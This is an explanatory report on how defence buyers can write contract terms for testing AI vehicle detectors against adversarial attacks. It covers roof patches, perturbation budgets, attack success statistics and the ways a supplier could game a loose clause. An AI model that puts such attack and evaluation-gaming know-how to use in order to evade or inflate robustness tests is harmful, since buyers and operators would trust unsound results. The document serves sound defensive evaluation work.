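Two 2025 Department of Defense guidebooks advise government teams that test systems during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. It asks teams to check that each requirement can be tested affordably. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* lists adversarial testing among its methods. Both are guidance, so a limit that binds a supplier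 has to come from the contract.

The British equivalent, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), requires each project to define performance targets for the conditions of use and to demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Security analyses must cover misleading inputs, and the project team must report any remaining known vulnerability to the risk owner. These requirements are closer to a contract term than anything in the US manual because they include a target and a confidence level, but each project has to supply the numbers.

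Directive 3000.09 sets US policy for weapons that can select or engage targets by themselves. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the directive calls for tests in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the probability and consequences of failures are as low as possible, but the National Academies' passage does not define "sufficient".

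In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, Congress also required a department-wide policy on AI security (Section 1512) and a security framework for the AI that the department buys (Section 1513). According to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), the policy must address threats such as model tampering and jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions) and include testing standards. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the framework must weigh the cost of security requirements against their benefits. Both accounts describe standards that the department still had to write, and neither mentions a permitted attack success rate.

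In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness", a common system for testing AI models from any supplier. The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, 2026). The harness must run adversarial prompts and attack patterns automatically, as the journalist Michael Peck reports, and its results must make clear what counts as a good score. The government would define the benchmarks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. This work could therefore produce a numerical limit, but the published accounts of the call do not contain one.

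A contract can take its vocabulary from technical standards. NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines terms such as "evasion", and the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a neural network's robustness. A contract that cites either one must still state its own limit.

No public military contract is known to set a numerical limit on attack success. Requirements for a particular weapon may be secret, so some contracts may well contain one. But DARPA (2025) wrote in slides for its SABER programme that assessment of AI-enabled battlefield systems "does not exist", which suggests that there was little practice to draw on.

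### Meeting a 10% limit without a better system

Suppose the buyer of the drone model from the earlier examples writes this clause:

"The attack success rate shall not exceed 10%."

The clause lets the supplier choose the attack. Three earlier results show how much that choice matters. They involve an ordinary image network attacked through queries, models that compare overhead images, and a shore camera used to detect attack boats.

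| Setting left open | Test that meets the limit | Test that exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | 500 queries: 3.5% | 5,000 queries: 51.8% |
| Access to the model | Changes computed on another model: 4.43% | Full access: 88.11% |
| Attacker's goal | Relabel the boat as benign: 0% | Hide the boat: up to 29% |

None of the systems changed between the two columns. A supplier could report any of the figures in the middle column truthfully.

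A supplier can also lower its reported attack success rate by choosing a small perturbation budget. If changes of 1/255 hide 6% of vehicles and changes of 8/255 hide 74%, the supplier tests at 1/255. It can also pick an attack that is poor at finding changes that work. This happened by mistake with SABRE, an image-cleaning defence, because its evaluation code corrupted the gradient that the attack relied on. Or the supplier can run ten attacks and report the average. If nine of them succeed on 3% of targets and the tenth on 65%, the average is 9.2%, although an enemy would use only the tenth.

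Changing the denominator of the attack success rate can turn a failed test into a pass. Suppose the model finds 700 of 1,000 vehicles and the attack then hides 84 of those 700. The attack success rate is 12%, but dividing by all 1,000 vehicles gives 8.4%. The supplier could also keep the proper formula and add 200 close-up pictures of trucks that no patch can hide, which lowers the rate to 84 out of 900, or 9.3%.

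If the supplier may repeat the test, it can also pass by chance. A system with a true attack success rate of 12% will show 10 or fewer successful attacks in a test on 100 targets about one time in three. With five fresh sets of targets, the supplier has an 87% chance of passing at least once, and the clause does not require it to report the other results.

The clause can favor a worse system. A program that reports a vehicle in every image never misses one, so no patch can hide a vehicle from it. The malware detectors described earlier are a less extreme example. Under a 10% limit, the buyer would have to reject the undefended detector and accept the most heavily trained one, even though it caught less than half as much ordinary malware.

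### The clause rewritten

The table shows the clause rewritten for one threat, a printed patch on a truck's roof. The numbers are invented, and a real buyer would set its own based on its missions.

| Item | Term |
|---|---|
| System | The version installed on the drone, with its image processing and confidence threshold fixed before the test |
| Targets | 300 separate passes over trucks that the system detects on a matching pass without a patch, at sites and times the supplier has not seen |
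| Viewing conditions | Heights, angles, light and weather in the proportions expected on missions |
| Success | The operator receives no detection of the truck at any point in a 20-second pass |
| Permitted change | One printed sheet of up to one square metre, flat on the roof, in any colours |
| Attacks | A published attack with stated software and settings, and an adaptive attack designed for this system; the testers print whichever pattern does better in their own trials |
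| Search effort | At least 500 processor-hours and 20 working days for two specialists |
| Queries | No limit in the workshop, none during the passes |
| Access | Parameters, architecture, image processing and the code of any defence |
| Tries | One pass per target |
| Limit | At most 21 successes in 300 passes |
| Ordinary performance | At least 90% of trucks without a patch detected, and at most one false report per flying hour |
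| Testers | A government team that the supplier neither chooses nor pays |
| Retest | After any change to the system, and at least once a year |

The first row matters because the model on the drone may differ from the one in the laboratory, since developers often compress a model to run on a small processor. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers should consider the effects of this compression. The confidence threshold has to stay fixed because a supplier could otherwise lower it for the patch test and raise it when testers count false reports.

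For the targets, contracts can follow the same manual, which requires an independent test set that shares no images with the developer's data and that the developers never see. The set should also include conditions that are new to the system.

The contract has to set a minimum for the search effort, although it sets a maximum for the permitted change. If it capped the testers' computing time at 500 hours, the supplier would benefit from a slow search. With a 500-hour minimum, the testers can continue if they are making progress. Computing time does not measure how hard the testers tried to break the defence, which is one reason the supplier should not help choose them.

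The Defense Innovation Unit wants a harness that gives "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", as quoted by Peck. Running the same attacks against every product favours one whose defence happens to confuse those attacks. Adaptive attacks differ between products, but testers can still treat bidders equally by spending the same effort and giving themselves the same access for each one.

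The field test doesn't need a randomly patterned sheet as a control, which a researcher would use to learn whether the computed pattern caused the failure. The buyer wants to know whether a square metre of printed material hides a truck, so a system that misses trucks under ordinary tarpaulins should also fail the test. The supplier may still want the control to find out what to repair.

The retest has to cover more than new training data. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, and the UK Ministry of Defence also wants evidence that performance holds after a substantial change to the host system, such as a new processor. Retraining on identical data also counts as a change because, according to the US manual, several training runs on the same inputs can produce different models.

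### What 300 trials can show

The limit of 21 successes, or 7%, allows for the margin of error. If the true rate were 10%, a test of 300 independent passes would produce 21 or fewer successes slightly less than 5% of the time. Meeting the limit therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. This favors the buyer over the supplier. A system with a true rate of 7% would meet the limit only a little more than half the time, and the supplier needs a true rate near 5% to meet it 95% of the time. With 1,000 passes, the limit could rise to just over 8%.

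A buyer with a stricter limit may want to see no successes at all. If each trial succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A higher success rate would make that result even less likely, so 300 trials without a success are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For n trials without a success, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.

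| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One successful attack in 300 trials, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the success rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Even if the true rate is 0.2%, at least one attack will succeed in about 45% of such tests, so a supplier would be reckless to accept a contract that allows none unless its system's true rate were far below 1%.

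Independent trials are hard to get from video. Three hundred frames from ten passes may behave more like ten trials, because the patch tends to work or fail for a whole pass. Ten trials without a successful attack only put the success rate below 26%. The rewritten clause therefore counts passes rather than frames, and requires separate sites and times.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose 270 of the 300 passes took place in daylight and 30 at dusk, and no attack succeeded. The rate for that mixture is below 1%, but the 30 dusk passes only show that the rate at dusk is below 9.5%. An enemy who can choose when to move will move at dusk if the patch works better then.

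The calculation also does not cover attacks that the testers did not use. If they flew over one printed pattern 300 times and it failed every time, the bound applies only to that pattern. Another team might compute a pattern that works on most passes, and more passes over the old pattern would tighten its bound without showing how well the new one works.

### Objections to a detailed clause

Carrying out the rewritten clause takes nearly eight weeks. If the system misses one truck in ten, the testers need about 333 passes without a patch to find 300 trucks that it detects, and then another 300 passes with a patch. At ten minutes per pass and six flying hours a day, the passes take about 18 days, on top of the 20 working days of attack design. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 that requires the adoption of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones,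 within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. A commander in a hurry would therefore have grounds to drop such a test.

Annual retests and frequent updates add to the testing burden. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a slide deck from the Pentagon's AI office, recommends running test plans automatically whenever a model changes. This is practical for digital attacks, which can run overnight on recorded footage. The contract could require digital tests after every update and reserve flight tests for major changes. Testers would then use the digital results only to decide whether an update needs a flight test, since adversarial patches can behave quite differently outdoors.

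A detailed clause also describes the threat as it stood when the parties signed. The National Academies report predicts that attacks on AI will evolve quickly, much as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s. The limit of one square metre may hold for years, because it depends on the size of a truck's roof, but the best method of computing a pattern may change within months. The contract can therefore fix the size limit and let the testers use any attack published up to a month before the test. The supplier then takes on a risk that it cannot fully price, and will probably charge for it. A compromise is to judge acceptance by the attacks known on a stated date and to deal with later ones through repairs.

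Suppliers who know the test will prepare for it. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a related problem in training, where a model learns to earn its reward without doing the intended job. It compares this to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. A supplier paid for a detector that resists flat printed sheets may train it on those sheets and leave it vulnerable to netting. Testers can keep the printed patterns secret, but it would be unfair to withhold payment because the detector failed against a type of attack the supplier wasn't told about. Testers could also try netting and use the result to decide a bonus or the next order.

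Access is likely to be the hardest point to negotiate. The manual tells test organisations to seek contract terms that give them a model's architecture and trained parameters. But the guidebook says some contractors are likely to regard model details and synthetic training data as valuable intellectual property. It suggests asking for bids at different levels of sharing, with test staff advising on how much time or money each level would save. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) traces the difficulty to the separation between the companies that develop military AI and the government organisations that test it, which makes many research methods unsuitable for defence purchases.

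Such bids can mislead the buyer. One supplier may share its parameters and report an attack success rate of 9%, while another refuses and reports 4% for attacks computed on a surrogate model. The two rates do not meet the conditions for comparison set out earlier, and choosing the supplier with the lower rate would reward it for withholding its parameters. The buyer could instead run the surrogate attacks on both products and put a price on the risk left by the missing white-box result. Alternatively, government testers could attack the model on the supplier's premises, so that the parameters stay there.

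Sometimes the supplier cannot grant access because part of the system belongs to someone else. JSP 936 accepts that most developers use commercial or open-source components, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires suppliers to make "compelling arguments" that these components do not undermine confidence in the product. If the component is a public base model, the enemy can download it too, so the supplier's argument would have to include an attack built on that model.

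### A curve or a table instead of one rate

A contract can set a maximum attack success rate for each of several perturbation sizes. For the roof patch, the supplier might have to meet one limit at half a square metre, another at one square metre and a third at two square metres.

| Patch area | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m² | 4% | 8% |
| 1 m² | 9% | 9% |
| 2 m² | 55% | 14% |

Both systems meet a 10% limit on attack success when the printed sheet is one square metre, but Supplier X's fails badly against a larger sheet, which costs the enemy very little to print. A curve of attack success against sheet size shows this weakness and gives suppliers less reason to train for a single size, but measuring three sizes instead of one triples the number of flights if each size needs 300 passes.

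A certified radius seems to avoid the choice of attack altogether, but the proofs available cover small changes and would exclude the sheet.

A contract could list several threat models in a table, with rows for a roof patch computed with full access to the model, a roof patch computed on a surrogate, camouflage netting, smoke, and a digital change to the video link. Each row needs its own limit on attack success rate, because an average would let good results against weak attacks offset a bad result against a strong one.

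More rows also give a good system more chances to fail. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 77% chance of passing them all. The buyer can reduce this risk by using larger samples, which raises the cost, or by making only the most important rows a condition of payment. For a drone that searches for vehicles, those rows probably include one for roof patches but not one for an L∞ haze, since the enemy would have to break into the drone to add a haze to the whole picture.

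### Attacker cost

A contract could set a minimum effort for a successful attack instead of limiting how often attacks succeed. For example, it could require that two specialists with full access need at least 60 working days to produce a patch that hides half the trucks. This is closer to what a commander wants to know, and it counts the human effort that Apruzzese and colleagues found missing from research papers.

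The effort a test team spent breaking a system is only an upper limit on the effort an attack requires. If one team succeeds after 60 days, another with a better idea may succeed in five. The supplier benefits from weak testers, because a slow team makes the system look harder to attack. The effort required can also fall after delivery. AI agents have already broken some published defences for a few dollars each, and a figure in working days from before such tools existed would be out of date. Measured effort is therefore more useful for comparing products that one team tested in the same month than as a ten-year guarantee.

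### A duty to repair

A contract can also set a deadline for fixing attacks discovered later. The supplier might have 14 days after notice of a working attack to deliver an update that reduces the attack's success rate to below 10%, without lowering the detection rate for ordinary trucks by more than one percentage point. The last condition prevents the supplier from countering the attack by making the rest of the system worse, and tests after the update would check it.

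A US bill would set similar deadlines for reporting. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand covering AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours, and vulnerabilities within seven days of finding them to be material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The duties Vincent lists concern information, so the contract would still have to set a deadline for repairs.

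In Britain, JSP 936 already requires monitoring during use and continued assurance after changes. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the US think tank CSIS, finds that these duties have not yet become concrete contract terms. It warns that a system can test well and still fail six months into use.

A supplier's duty to repair a model depends on someone noticing the attack. If an army takes 60 days to discover that a pattern has been hiding trucks, the supplier takes 14 days to fix the model and the update takes one more day to reach every drone, the enemy can use the pattern for 75 days. Halving the repair time would cut that by only seven days, while regular checks against a second sensor might cut it by several weeks. A contract with strict repair deadlines but no monitoring requirement would therefore do little to shorten the longest part of the delay.

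Some attacks may have no quick repair, and the contract must also provide for that case. In its manual, the Department of Defense asks test organisations to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode, but an earlier version will not help if it has the same weakness. For the drone, the safer mode might be an operator who watches the full video, and the contract could require the supplier to pay for the extra staff until the repair arrives.
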